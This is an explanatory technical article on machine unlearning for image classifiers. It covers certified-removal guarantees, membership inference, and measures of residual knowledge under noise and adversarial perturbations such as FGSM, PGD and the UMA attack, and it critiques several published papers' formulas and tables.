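# Residual knowledge after machine unlearning, and how targeted attacks and random noise detect it

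## What does machine unlearning promise, and how is it usually checked?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for making a trained machine-learning model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data. It is usually done in response to a deletion request. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Flickr, whose users supplied pictures that many image-recognition models learned from. A user may later ask for their pictures to be removed. Removing a photograph's influence from a model is harder than deleting a file from a database, because the model typically holds no copy of the photograph to find and erase, only a very large set of numerical weights that the photograph helped to shape.

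Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, interpret the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as applying to trained models as well as databases. Under that interpretation, the obvious way to comply with a deletion request is to train a new model without the user's data. This takes a great deal of computing for a large model and must be repeated for the next request. Unlearning methods aim to achieve the same result with less computing.

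### The three models

The forget set is the training examples that a request names, and the retain set is all the other training examples. The original model is trained on both sets, and applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and it is the standard of comparison because it has never been trained on the forget set. Unlearning is meant to avoid this retraining, so an operator answering real requests will normally not have a retrained model. Researchers train one anyway, on datasets small enough to make that practical, and measure how close each unlearning method comes to matching it.

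Hsu and colleagues run their main test with ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as airplane and cat. After setting some images aside for validation, they had 4,000 training images of airplanes and used 2,000 of them as the forget set. This is called sample unlearning because the forget set contains only some of a class's examples, rather than all 4,000 as in class unlearning.

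An unlearned model should behave quite differently in the two tasks. After sample unlearning, the retrained model can still recognise airplanes because it was trained on the other 2,000 airplane images. After class unlearning, it has no training examples labelled "airplane", so it never predicts that label and gets every forgotten image wrong.

In one set-up, Hsu and colleagues used "small CIFAR-5", a subset of CIFAR-10 with 200 training images in each of five classes. They first trained a network on the full CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on all of the small set's images to get the original model, and on only the retain set to get the retrained one. The full CIFAR-10 appears to have included the forgotten images, in which case the "retrained" model had already seen them before fine-tuning. The full CIFAR-10 test does not have this problem, so it better shows how a model trained without the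 forget set behaves.

### What the formal guarantee promises

Training a neural network involves chance. The starting weights are random and the examples arrive in random order, so the same procedure on the same data gives a different model each time. What a training procedure fixes is a probability distribution over models, and the formal definition of successful unlearning compares two such distributions. Write R for the model that retraining produces and U for the model that unlearning produces. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set T of possible models,

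Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ, and

Pr[R ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ T] + δ.

The condition comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can depend on any one person's data. Guo and colleagues applied the condition to deletion and called it certified removal. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) states the same condition.

T can be any property of a model, such as labeling a particular photograph an airplane. Suppose 20% of retrained models have the property, and take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The two inequalities then require that between about 17% and 23% of unlearned models have it. A smaller ε narrows this range, and δ allows for rare cases in which the e^ε bound fails. When both are zero, the two distributions are identical. This is called exact unlearning, and retraining achieves it trivially. Unlearning that meets only a looser bound is called approximate.

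The guarantee's e^ε bound applies to a ratio of probabilities. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes it as a bound on the probability of telling the two models apart, which cannot be quite right because e^ε is never below 1 and a probability is never above it. Under the guarantee, according to a theorem in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024), an adversary who tries to infer which examples a model has unlearned has an advantage over guessing of at most 2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)), on a scale where 1 means complete success. With δ = 0, this limit is about 0.10 for ε = 0.1 and about 0.92 for ε = 1, so the guarantee is very weak at ε = 1.

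The guarantee applies to the distributions of models that unlearning and retraining produce, not to any two particular models. Suppose retraining produces one of two models, each half the time, and unlearning does exactly the same. Then ε and δ are both zero, but independent runs of the two procedures will produce different models half the time, and those models may label some images differently. Hsu and colleagues write that the unlearned and retrained models cannot disagree at ε = δ = 0, but this follows only if training is deterministic. The distinction matters because nearly every experiment in this field compares a handful of particular models, and comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model does not by itself establish or refute a guarantee.

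An unlearned model can also reveal a deleted example even when its weights are close to those of a retrained model. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training example has its own input feature, so the weight on a feature is zero unless the matching example was in the data. If an unlearning method shrinks this weight to nearly zero, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight is not exactly zero knows the example was there. Their method therefore removes most of the example's influence with a single correction step (a Newton update, which uses the curvature of the loss) and hides what remains with random noise added to the training objective.

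Their proof covers linear models with a convex loss, meaning a training objective with a single lowest point. Deep networks lack such an objective, and Hsu and colleagues point out that the theory behind these certificates assumes a unique best model or a unique distribution that training converges to. They applied Guo and colleagues' method only to the last layer of ResNet-18. For most deep networks, then, the practical evidence of unlearning comes from measurements.

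### The usual checks

All these measurements have the same plan: read some number off the unlearned model, read the same number off the retrained model, and compare.

The simplest measure is accuracy on the forget set. Hsu and colleagues instead report the share of forget-set images that a model gets wrong, under the slightly confusing name "unlearn accuracy". They also report accuracy on the retain set and on test images that no model trained on, to check that unlearning has not badly damaged the model.

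Membership inference tests whether an outsider could guess, from a model's behaviour, that an example was in its training data. In the CIFAR-10 sample-unlearning test, the attacker is a small classifier whose only input is the probability a model gives to the correct label. The researchers train it to separate retain images ("seen") from test images ("unseen"), then run it on the forgotten images. The score is the share of forgotten images it classifies as unseen.

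Relearning time is how long a model takes to relearn the forgotten material. Hsu and colleagues measure it by fine-tuning each model on the forget set and counting the epochs (passes through the data) until its loss on that set is within 5% of the original model's. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. A model that reaches the 5% threshold almost immediately probably had not forgotten much.

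The average gap is the mean absolute difference between a model's retain, forget, test and membership-inference scores and those of the retrained model. It excludes relearning time. For the original model on CIFAR-10, the four differences are 0.00, 9.47, 1.46 and 22.43 percentage points, which average 8.34.

The figures below are means over three runs of the CIFAR-10 test by Hsu and colleagues. Gradient descent here means further training on the retain set alone, and the noisy version adds random noise to each step. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, and NegGrad+ combines this with training on the retain set.

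| Model | Forgotten images wrong (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Forgotten images called "unseen" (%) | Average gap | Relearning time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 94.76 | 0.07 | 8.34 | – |
| Retrained | 9.47 | 93.30 | 22.50 | 0.00 | 17.33 |
| Gradient descent | 0.00 | 94.29 | 0.10 | 8.22 | 0.20 |
| Noisy gradient descent | 10.67 | 90.70 | 3.70 | 6.27 | 20.67 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.37 | 85.98 | 0.00 | 21.25 | 1.00 |
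| NegGrad+ | 14.00 | 92.02 | 18.18 | 2.71 | 1.00 |

The retrained model has never seen the 2,000 forgotten airplane pictures, but it still labels more than 90% of them correctly because it is good at recognizing new pictures of airplanes. An unlearned model that got all of them wrong would behave differently from a model that had never trained on them, and its errors would reveal which pictures had been forgotten. Gradient ascent partly shows this problem. It mislabels 61% of the forgotten pictures, and its test accuracy is almost nine points lower than the original model's.

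The target for a membership inference score is also the retrained model's score, not 100%. Hsu and colleagues say that an ideal unlearned model should lead the attacker to call the forgotten images unseen, but the attacker calls only 22.50% of them unseen even when it examines the retrained model. It gets the rest wrong, presumably because the retrained model is about as confident on an easy new airplane as on one it trained on.

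The checks also disagree with each other, which is a good reason to run several. Noisy gradient descent comes within about a point of the retrained model on the forgotten images, yet the attacker still recognises nearly all of them as training data. NegGrad+ has a small average gap and then relearns the forget set in a single epoch, where the retrained model needs about 17. (That 17 is a rough figure, with a standard deviation of 6.65 over the three runs.)

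### Altering an image slightly

Every score so far comes from unaltered images. Testing how a model behaves near an image requires a definition of "near". An image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, so a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. An altered copy x′ lies in the ball of radius τ around the original image x if the distance between them is at most τ. Two common distances are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number, and ℓ₂, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

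A common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.03. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets every value change by up to eight steps, which is hard to see. The same limit is far stricter in ℓ₂. If all 3,072 values change by 8/255, the straight-line distance is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than fifty times the limit.

Gaussian noise is the simplest way to make an altered copy. Add to every value an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation τ:

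x′ = x + τ · n, with each entry of n drawn from N(0, 1).

The noise does not depend on the model. Hsu and colleagues describe their noisy copies as draws from an ℓ₂ ball of radius τ, but the code setting they report makes τ the standard deviation of the noise. This makes τ a typical size rather than a limit, and about a third of the values move by more than τ. When τ is 8/255, a typical noisy copy is about 1.74 from the original in straight-line distance.

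An adversarial attack, by contrast, consults the model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. It then moves every value by the full τ in that direction:

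x′ = x + τ · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. (Papers on attacks usually write ε for the radius, which has nothing to do with the ε of the guarantee.) Only the sign of the gradient counts. If its first three entries are 0.2, −0.01 and 3, the first three values move by +τ, −τ and +τ. The result goes back into the range from 0 to 1 by clipping. On handwritten digits, with a generous τ of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9%.

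This attack is untargeted. It makes the correct label less likely and leaves open which wrong label takes its place. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) gives the reason for wanting more control: where a data set has many similar classes, an untargeted attack tends to produce dull mistakes, while an attack aimed at one chosen label can turn a dog into an airplane. The change to the formula is small, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) prints the two versions side by side. Replace the correct label y with the chosen label t, and the plus with a minus:

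x′ = x − τ · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t)).

The step now reduces the loss for t, so t becomes more likely. In most of the literature, t is a wrong label because the aim is to fool the model, but the formula allows any label. For a forgotten image, t can be the correct label, which pushes the unlearned model towards the answer it was supposed to lose (a true-label attack), or another label, which pushes the model away from that answer (a wrong-label attack). Results from the two attacks mean very different things.

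FGSM takes a single step, and the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide to the loss at the far end of it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₖ, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π brings the result back into the ball. For ℓ∞, Π only clips each value to within τ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. A targeted version again uses t and a minus sign. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats PGD as close to the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, and one of its experiments uses 100,000 random starting points within each image's ball. Hsu and colleagues also start from a random point and use steps of 2/255, so four steps in a constant direction can go from the centre of an 8/255 ball to its edge.

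### What the usual checks leave out

In principle, the formal guarantee also covers altered copies of the forgotten images. As Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, the same ε and δ apply to anything computed from the model, including its output on an altered image or an attack built against it. But few deep networks come with such a guarantee, and the checks used instead involve only the original images. Forget-set accuracy and membership inference query the model on those images, and relearning time is measured by training on them again.

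The CIFAR-10 test covers 2,000 images, each of which has many slightly altered copies. If pixel values are whole numbers and we ignore the ends of the scale, there are 17 to the power 3,072 different images within 8/255 of a given image, a number with 3,780 digits. The unlearned and retrained models can agree on the original image but disagree on slightly altered copies. Hsu and colleagues illustrate this on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements. Both models label a forgotten example correctly, but the unlearned model also labels more of its altered copies correctly. They call this surplus residual knowledge and measure it as a ratio between the two models' rates of correct answers on the altered copies.

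## How is residual knowledge around a forgotten example measured?

Two research groups began using the phrase "residual knowledge" at almost the same time in 2025, and they measure it against different models. *Are We Really Unlearning?* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, uses it for cases where the unlearned model no longer recognises a forgotten image but often recognises slightly altered copies of it, while a retrained model recognises none of those copies. Their full paper, at the NeurIPS conference later that year, loosens both conditions. The unlearned model may still recognise the forgotten image, and the retrained model may recognise some of the copies. Residual knowledge then depends on which model recognises more of the copies.

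Xuan and Li (2025) compare the unlearned model with the original model instead. They look for an altered input that makes the unlearned model reproduce the original model's output. Their paper first appeared in April 2025 as *Verifying Robust Unlearning: Probing Residual Knowledge in Unlearned Models* and later became a benchmark called RUB (Robust Unlearning Benchmark).

### A ratio of two success rates

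Take one forgotten image x with correct label y, say a picture of an airplane. Choose one unlearned model m and one retrained model a, and keep both fixed. Hsu and colleagues define the residual knowledge ratio around this image as

r = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y],

where x′ is a random altered copy of x at radius τ. The numerator is the probability that the unlearned model labels such a copy correctly, and the denominator is the same probability for the retrained model. Neither probability has a formula for a deep network, so Hsu and colleagues estimate them by counting:

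1. Make 100 altered copies of the image.
2. Give all 100 to the unlearned model and count its correct labels.
3. Give the same 100 to the retrained model and count its correct labels.
4. Divide the unlearned model's count by the retrained model's count.
5. Do this for every forgotten image and average the ratios.

If the unlearned model labels 80 copies correctly and the retrained model labels 50 correctly, r is 80/50 = 1.6. A value of 1 means the two models have the same success rate. Hsu and colleagues treat any value above 1 as residual knowledge. They consider a value below 1 more tolerable, because the unlearned model has then lost some of its ability to recognise the image, but the difference from the retrained model could still reveal which images are in the forget set.

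Using the same copies for both models makes the estimate less variable, because a batch with many hard copies lowers both counts. With 100 copies, the ratio of 1.6 would have a standard error of about 0.18 if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, and a smaller one if both models tend to get the same copies wrong.

The ratio r is similar to the ratio of probabilities that the formal guarantee of unlearning limits. If the probabilities in r covered the randomness of training as well as the random noise, a guarantee with δ = 0 would limit r to e^ε, or about 1.11 for ε = 0.1. But r is measured on one particular model of each kind, so this limit does not apply.

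With Gaussian noise, the 100 copies are independent random draws, as the definition requires. With an attack such as PGD, each copy is the end point of a search. Hsu and colleagues run the search on the unlearned model, m, and then give the result to both models, so r compares how often the two models classify these copies correctly. A perturbation computed from m's gradients will usually affect m more than a. A true-label attack therefore tends to raise r and a wrong-label attack tends to lower it, even if m retains nothing of the forgotten image. Hsu and colleagues call their attacks targeted, but they do not state which label the attacks target when they measure r.

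FGSM poses another problem because it involves no randomness. One hundred runs on the same image would give 100 identical copies, and each model would get either all of them right or all of them wrong. The code setting that Hsu and colleagues list for FGSM actually runs PGD from a random starting point, which would explain how they got 100 different copies.

### When the retrained model is never right

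The ratio is undefined when its denominator is zero, which is normally the case in class unlearning because the retrained model gets every forgotten image wrong. Hsu and colleagues still plot curves of r for class unlearning on small CIFAR-5, and they do not explain how they handled the division. The retrained model may have labeled a few altered copies correctly, because its pre-training on all of CIFAR-10 included the forgotten class.

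The same problem occurs in sample unlearning, where it is easier to overlook. The small CIFAR-5 forget set has 100 images. Hsu and colleagues test several methods on it, including NTK, which treats the network as approximately linear and computes a single correction to its weights. Without noise, the retrained model gets 13 of the 100 images wrong and the NTK model gets 7 wrong. So the NTK model gets at least 6 images right that the retrained model gets wrong, and for each of these the ratio is 1 divided by 0. But in another table in the same paper, the share of images with a ratio above 1 is 0.00% at zero noise. If the two tables describe the same models, Hsu and colleagues must have left these images out or counted them as not exceeding 1.

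This loss matters because an image that the unlearned model recognises and the retrained model never does is the clearest case of residual knowledge, and it closely matches the workshop paper's description of the problem.

The ratio is also unreliable when its denominator is near zero. Suppose the retrained model would label 2% of all possible noisy copies correctly. In a batch of 100, it gets none right about 13% of the time, which leaves the ratio undefined. In other batches it might get one right, or four. With the same numerator, the ratio is four times as large in the first case as in the second, although neither model has changed.

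### Averaging the ratios

Small denominators matter even more after averaging, because a mean of ratios can be very different from the ratio of the totals. Here is an invented forget set of two images, with 100 copies of each:

| | Correct, unlearned model | Correct, retrained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Image B | 4 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Mean of the two ratios | | | 2.25 |
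| Ratio of the totals | 54 | 101 | 0.53 |

Over the whole forget set, the retrained model is right almost twice as often as the unlearned one. The mean of 2.25 still suggests a large amount of residual knowledge because image B determines it, even though both models fail on nearly every copy of that image.

The ratio is also biased upward, even when unlearning is perfect. Suppose that, because of chance in training, a retrained model recognises either 90% or 30% of the copies of some image, with equal probability. If unlearning is exact, the unlearned model has the same two possibilities, independently. The four equally likely pairs of models give ratios of 1, 3, 1/3 and 1, which average about 1.33. More generally, if two positive success rates are independent and have the same distribution, their expected ratio is above 1 whenever the rates vary.

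A mean ratio somewhat above 1 does not by itself show that a model failed to forget. Hsu and colleagues leave the retrained model out of their graphs because its ratio is 1 by definition, but this is true only when they compare that model with itself. A second model, retrained in a separate run, may have a different ratio.

Hsu and colleagues also report the share of forgotten images whose own ratio exceeds 1. A few huge ratios can't distort this measure, but it needs a baseline too. If unlearning were exact, neither model would have an advantage, so an image would be as likely to have a ratio above 1 as below it. The share above 1 should therefore be compared with the share below 1, which they don't report.

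### Does a ratio of 1 mean that the models agree?

Two different models m and a can have r = 1, although Hsu and colleagues write that this can occur only when m and a are the same model. Suppose that, of 100 copies, the unlearned model labels only copies 1 to 50 correctly and the retrained model only copies 51 to 100. Each is right half the time, so r = 1, but they never both label the same copy correctly.

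A direct measure of this difference is disagreement, the share of copies to which the two models give different labels. It includes copies where one model is right and the other wrong, and copies where both are wrong in different ways. Hsu and colleagues claim that r limits disagreement from both sides. To simplify their formula, write p for the unlearned model's success rate and q for the retrained model's, so that r = p/q. The claim is then

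p(1 − q) ≤ disagreement ≤ 1 − pq.

The proof of the lower limit starts from the correct observation that the models disagree on every copy that m labels correctly and a labels incorrectly. The probability of disagreement is therefore at least the probability of that combination. The proof then calculates this probability by multiplying p, the chance that m is right, by 1 − q, the chance that a is wrong. The proof of the upper limit similarly takes the chance that both are right to be pq.

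Multiplying the two models' probabilities is valid only if their answers are independent. But both models receive the same noisy copy, so noise that blurs the airplane's outline makes both more likely to fail, even if they were trained independently. For one fixed copy, multiplying would be valid if the probabilities were taken over many independent training runs. Hsu and colleagues instead fix the models and vary the copies, because they regard the distributions over models as intractable.

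The lower limit fails when m and a are the same model, with a success rate of 50%. The formula gives a disagreement of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the actual disagreement is 0 because the outputs are identical. The upper limit fails in the example with copies 1 to 50 and 51 to 100, where the formula gives at most 0.75 but the actual disagreement is 1.

The paper's tables contain a counterexample to the lower limit. They list the retrained model's disagreement with itself as zero at every noise level, as it must be. On small CIFAR-5, with noise of τ = 0.0031, this model gets 12.73% of the copies wrong. The forget set has 100 images, so the percentage would be a whole number if the model got each image's copies either all right or all wrong. The model must therefore get some copies right and others wrong for at least one image. For that image, the formula gives a lower limit above zero,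 even though the actual disagreement is zero.

Without the assumption of independence, the two success rates still limit disagreement, but less tightly:

|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of 1 and 2 − p − q.

If m is right on 80 of 100 copies and a is right on 50, the models must disagree on at least 30 copies, because m is right on 30 more than a. They must also both be right on at least 30, because their correct answers total 130 and there are only 100 copies. They therefore disagree on between 30% and 70% of the copies. Hsu and colleagues' formula gives a narrower range of 40% to 60%, which excludes cases that can occur.

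They also write that disagreement approaches zero as r approaches 1, but their formula does not support this. For r = 1 and q = 0.5, it gives a range of 0.25 to 0.75, and the range shrinks to zero only if both models are always right.

The measurements on CIFAR-10 do not support it either. Hsu and colleagues propose RURK, a fine-tuning method that penalises the model for correct answers on altered copies of forgotten images. On the unaltered forget set, the RURK model gets 11.10% of the images wrong and the retrained model gets 10.20% wrong. The RURK model's accuracy divided by the retrained model's is 0.99, yet the two models disagree on 15.15% of the images. The original model gets every image right, so its ratio is further from 1, at 1.11, but it disagrees with the retrained model on only 10.20% of the images. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement and the ratio can diverge when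 there are more than two classes, and that they designed RURK to control the ratio.

Before introducing the ratio, the paper identifies its main concern, which is that the unlearned model may label a copy correctly when the retrained model does not. The ratio does not determine how often this happens. If the unlearned model labels 80 of 100 copies correctly and the retrained model labels 50 correctly, the number of such copies could be anything from 30 to 50. If both label 50 correctly, it could be anything from 0 to 50. Counting these copies directly would require no extra computation, since both models already label every copy, and it would work even when the retrained model is never right. Counting the copies that only the retrained model labels correctly would provide the missing baseline.

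Hsu and colleagues prefer the ratio r because it is easier to control than disagreement, which involves every combination of labels. An operator without a retrained model cannot calculate r, but can still reduce its numerator by training the unlearned model to give fewer correct answers near the forgotten images, as RURK does. Because RURK cannot detect when r reaches 1, it can push the ratio well below 1.

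### Steering the model back to its old output

The attack that Xuan and Li propose, the Unlearning Mapping Attack or UMA, needs no retrained model. They call an unlearning method robust if, for every forgotten image and every permitted change to it, the unlearned model's output stays at least a chosen distance from the output the original model gave for the unaltered image. UMA searches for a change that breaks this condition. With f for the original model and fᵤ for the unlearned one, it looks for

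the δ that minimises D[fᵤ(x + δ), f(x)].

Here δ is the change to the image and D is a measure of how different two outputs are. For image classifiers, Xuan and Li suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The search is PGD with the sign reversed, so that each step reduces the difference:

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ − α · sign(∇D).

The search starts from random noise, and the only constraint in Xuan and Li's printed algorithm is that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. In the classification tests, they also limit each pixel's change to 8/255 or 16/255, because without a limit an attacker could replace a forgotten picture of an airplane with a picture of a different airplane.

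For a classifier, UMA is nearly the same as a true-label attack, as long as the original model labels the image correctly and confidently. Suppose the original model assigns a forgotten picture of an airplane a probability of 0.98 for "airplane" and 0.01 each for "bird" and "ship". If D weights the labels by these probabilities, as the usual form of the divergence does, the airplane term dominates, and matching the outputs mostly means raising the unlearned model's probability for "airplane". In Xuan and Li's CIFAR-10 tests, the original model labels every forgotten image correctly.

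Their main score, "unlearning accuracy", is the share of forgotten images that the unlearned model labels correctly after the attack. Lower is better. Hsu and colleagues use the similar name "unlearn accuracy" for the share of forgotten images that a model gets wrong. A model that mislabels the entire forget set therefore scores 0 under the first definition and 100 under the second.

UMA succeeds on an image if its search ends at one altered copy with the old label, whereas r depends on how many of 100 random copies each model labels correctly. An image could therefore count as fully recovered under UMA even if nearly every random copy of it gets a wrong label.

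The UMA score depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. The supplement to *RUB* tests this on CIFAR-10 with SalUn, an unlearning method that updates weights at different rates according to a map of their importance. With a limit of 16/255 and a step size of 1/255, the attack generally recovers more labels as the number of steps increases, up to nearly 200 steps. With the number of steps fixed at 100, step sizes between 0.7/255 and 1/255 work best. Larger steps lead the search in wrong directions, and smaller ones slow it down. A low score may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search was too short. Xuan and Li acknowledge that the problem is non-convex and the search can stop at a suboptimal point, so they treat a failed attack as evidence of robustness, not proof.

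They also run membership inference on the attacked images. For this, they train ten "shadow" models on samples from the dataset, record each model's outputs on images it has and has not trained on, and train one small classifier per class to tell the two apart. The resulting score is hard to interpret as independent evidence, because UMA makes the output resemble the one the original model gave for a training image. A classifier that sees only outputs should therefore become more likely to call the image a training example.

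The same design works for image models. For a model that fills in missing parts of an image, D is the mean squared difference between the two reconstructions. For a text-to-image model, the attacker changes the prompt, and D compares the two models' estimates of the noise to remove at each step of generation.

### The smallest change that restores the label

Both r and UMA fix a radius in advance. It is also possible to measure the radius itself, by finding the smallest change that makes the unlearned model recognise a forgotten image again:

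ρ(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which m(x′) = y.

Hsu and colleagues suggest using this for membership inference, arguing that a small ρ may indicate that the image was once in the training data. They leave testing this idea to future research.

For a linear model with two labels, ρ has an exact formula. Suppose the model gives the correct label when the score w · x + b is positive. If the score is now negative, ρ is the straight-line distance to the nearest point with a score of zero, which is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₂. With w = (3, 4) and a score of −1, ρ = 1/5 = 0.2. For ℓ∞ distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so ρ ≈ 0.14.

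A deep network has no such formula, but an attacker can estimate ρ by binary search. The attacker first runs a true-label PGD attack with a limit of 8/255. If it succeeds, the attacker tries 4/255, and if that fails, 6/255, and so on. The smallest radius at which the attack succeeds is an upper bound on ρ, because a better attack might have found a closer point.

In sample unlearning, this measure is uninformative for most images because the model still labels them correctly, so no change is needed and ρ is zero. After noisy gradient descent, for example, a CIFAR-10 model still labels about 89% of the forgotten images correctly. The natural alternative for these images is the distance to the decision boundary, which is how far one must move the image before the model loses the correct label. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) uses a measure of this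 kind on ordinary trained models. One would expect this distance to follow the opposite pattern from ρ, with a large value suggesting that the image was in the training data. A test that combines correctly and incorrectly labelled images must therefore not treat the two distances as one scale.

Other membership attacks use related signals. Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, estimate how much a model's output varies near a training example. *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (2025) bases its attack on the iterations of an adversarial search. Hsu and colleagues cite both papers, and *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage* by Del Grosso and colleagues (2022), as signs that a model's behaviour near an image can strengthen membership inference.

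To infer membership from the distance ρ, an attacker needs to compare it with a reference, such as the distance for the same image in a retrained model or typical distances for images whose membership is known. The distance alone is not enough, because a clear picture of an airplane may need only a tiny change before any competent model recognises it, whether or not that model trained on it.

### What each measurement requires

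All of these measurements require the forgotten images, and most also require the correct labels. Counting disagreement under Gaussian noise does not, because it only compares the two models' answers with each other. Hsu and colleagues consider access to the forgotten images a reasonable assumption, since a user who requests deletion must supply the data or allow the operator to retrieve it. The other requirements differ:

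| Measurement | Models | Access to gradients |
|---|---|---|
| r or disagreement, Gaussian noise | Unlearned and retrained | None |
| r or disagreement, FGSM or PGD | Unlearned and retrained | Unlearned model |
| UMA | Unlearned and original | Unlearned model |
| Smallest change, found with PGD | Unlearned, plus a reference for comparison | Unlearned model |

An operator who has just carried out a deletion request has both the original and unlearned models, so can run UMA immediately. Calculating r also requires a retrained model, so r is mainly a research measure for comparing methods. An outsider who can only submit images and read the labels can add Gaussian noise to a photograph and count how often the unlearned model recognises it. This gives the numerator of r, but the denominator requires a retrained model, which the outsider doesn't have.

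## Why can a model still recognise altered copies of what it has forgotten?

Both r and UMA test for correct answers on images near a forgotten one. Such answers are possible because a classifier assigns a label to every possible image, so training on one picture of an airplane also changes the labels of many similar images. The images labelled "airplane" form a region whose edge is the decision boundary. An unlearning method can move this boundary just far enough to change the forgotten picture's label while leaving most of the surrounding region unchanged.

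In a linear model, we can calculate this exactly. Let d be the distance from the picture to the boundary, counted as negative if the picture is on the wrong side. Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ moves the picture in every direction at once, but only the movement towards or away from the boundary can change the label, and that movement also has standard deviation τ. The share of noisy copies with the correct label is therefore Φ(d/τ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Here are three invented models with τ = 0.03:

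| Model | d | Label of the picture itself | Noisy copies labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.060 | Correct | 98% |
| Unlearned | −0.003 | Wrong | 46% |
| Retrained | −0.030 | Wrong | 16% |

The unlearned and retrained models both get the picture wrong, so forget-set accuracy cannot tell them apart. But r is about 2.9.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses the same relationship in reverse, estimating the distance to the boundary from accuracy under noise. The formula is only a guide for deep networks, because their boundaries are curved. Still, there is evidence that training on an image pushes the boundary away from it. In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020), changing a model's label typically took a larger perturbation for a training image than for an unseen one. The CIFAR-10 measurements by Hsu and colleagues fit this. With noise of τ =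 0.0063, the original model labels essentially every copy of the forgotten airplanes correctly, while the retrained model gets 11.5% wrong. At τ = 0.0314, the original model gets 16.6% wrong and the retrained model 26.7%.

The retrained model is still right on 73% of the copies at the larger noise level, because it learned from 2,000 other airplanes. Most of the region would therefore exist even without the forgotten pictures. A method for sample unlearning has to shrink the region to the size it would have in a retrained model, without having that model for comparison.

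### What each unlearning method leaves behind

The simplest method is gradient descent on the retain set. After ten epochs of it, the CIFAR-10 model still labels every image in the forget set correctly. The original model already labels every retain image correctly, which probably leaves very little gradient to follow, and the objective doesn't include the forget images. The rationale for the method is that when the forget set is small, the best weights with and without it should be close together, so a few more training steps should lead from one to the other.

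Training on the retain set can reverse earlier unlearning. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found that fine-tuning on retained images alone could raise accuracy on forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%. The model may relearn some labels from similar retained images, but such a complete recovery suggests that much of the information was still in the weights.

Noisy gradient descent adds noise to all the weights, whether or not the forgotten images shaped them. In the CIFAR-10 test, this noise makes the region in which the model recognises altered copies too small. At τ = 0.0314, the model mislabels 91% of the noisy copies, compared with 27% for the retrained model.

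Gradient ascent works on the forgotten images directly. According to Hsu and colleagues, an early version saved every training update that involved the forget set and later reversed them, which takes far too much memory for a large model. The version they test takes new steps that raise the loss on the forgotten images. How far the boundary moves around each image then depends on how the network generalises from that image. NegGrad+ adds a counterweight by minimising

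(loss on the retain set) − β · (loss on the forget set), with β = 0.001.

The retained airplane images now pull the region back towards its old shape. Both losses are computed on unaltered training images, so the objective does not directly constrain how the model behaves between those images. Hsu and colleagues take the NegGrad+ model's quick relearning as a sign that it retains knowledge implicitly.

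Four other methods appear in the same CIFAR-10 test:

| Model | Forgotten images wrong (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Forgotten images called "unseen" (%) | Relearning time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 9.47 | 100.00 | 93.30 | 22.50 | 17.33 |
| EU-k | 1.12 | 99.34 | 92.97 | 0.87 | 4.33 |
| CF-k | 0.00 | 100.00 | 94.38 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 12.45 | 99.61 | 92.70 | 7.10 | >30 |
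| SSD | 66.45 | 96.49 | 88.59 | 5.12 | 7.33 |

EU-k and CF-k change only the last k layers of the network. EU-k resets those layers and retrains them on the retain set, while CF-k fine-tunes them from their existing weights. The earlier layers keep their weights from the original model, including whatever the forgotten images contributed to them.

Whether this affects the output depends on the task. In class unlearning on CIFAR-10, EU-k gets every forgotten image wrong and has the smallest average gap of any method, 0.84. Its new final layers are trained without any examples labelled "airplane", so they don't learn to produce that label. In sample unlearning, the new layers are trained on the 2,000 remaining airplanes and learn to attach the label to the old features, which the forgotten images helped shape.

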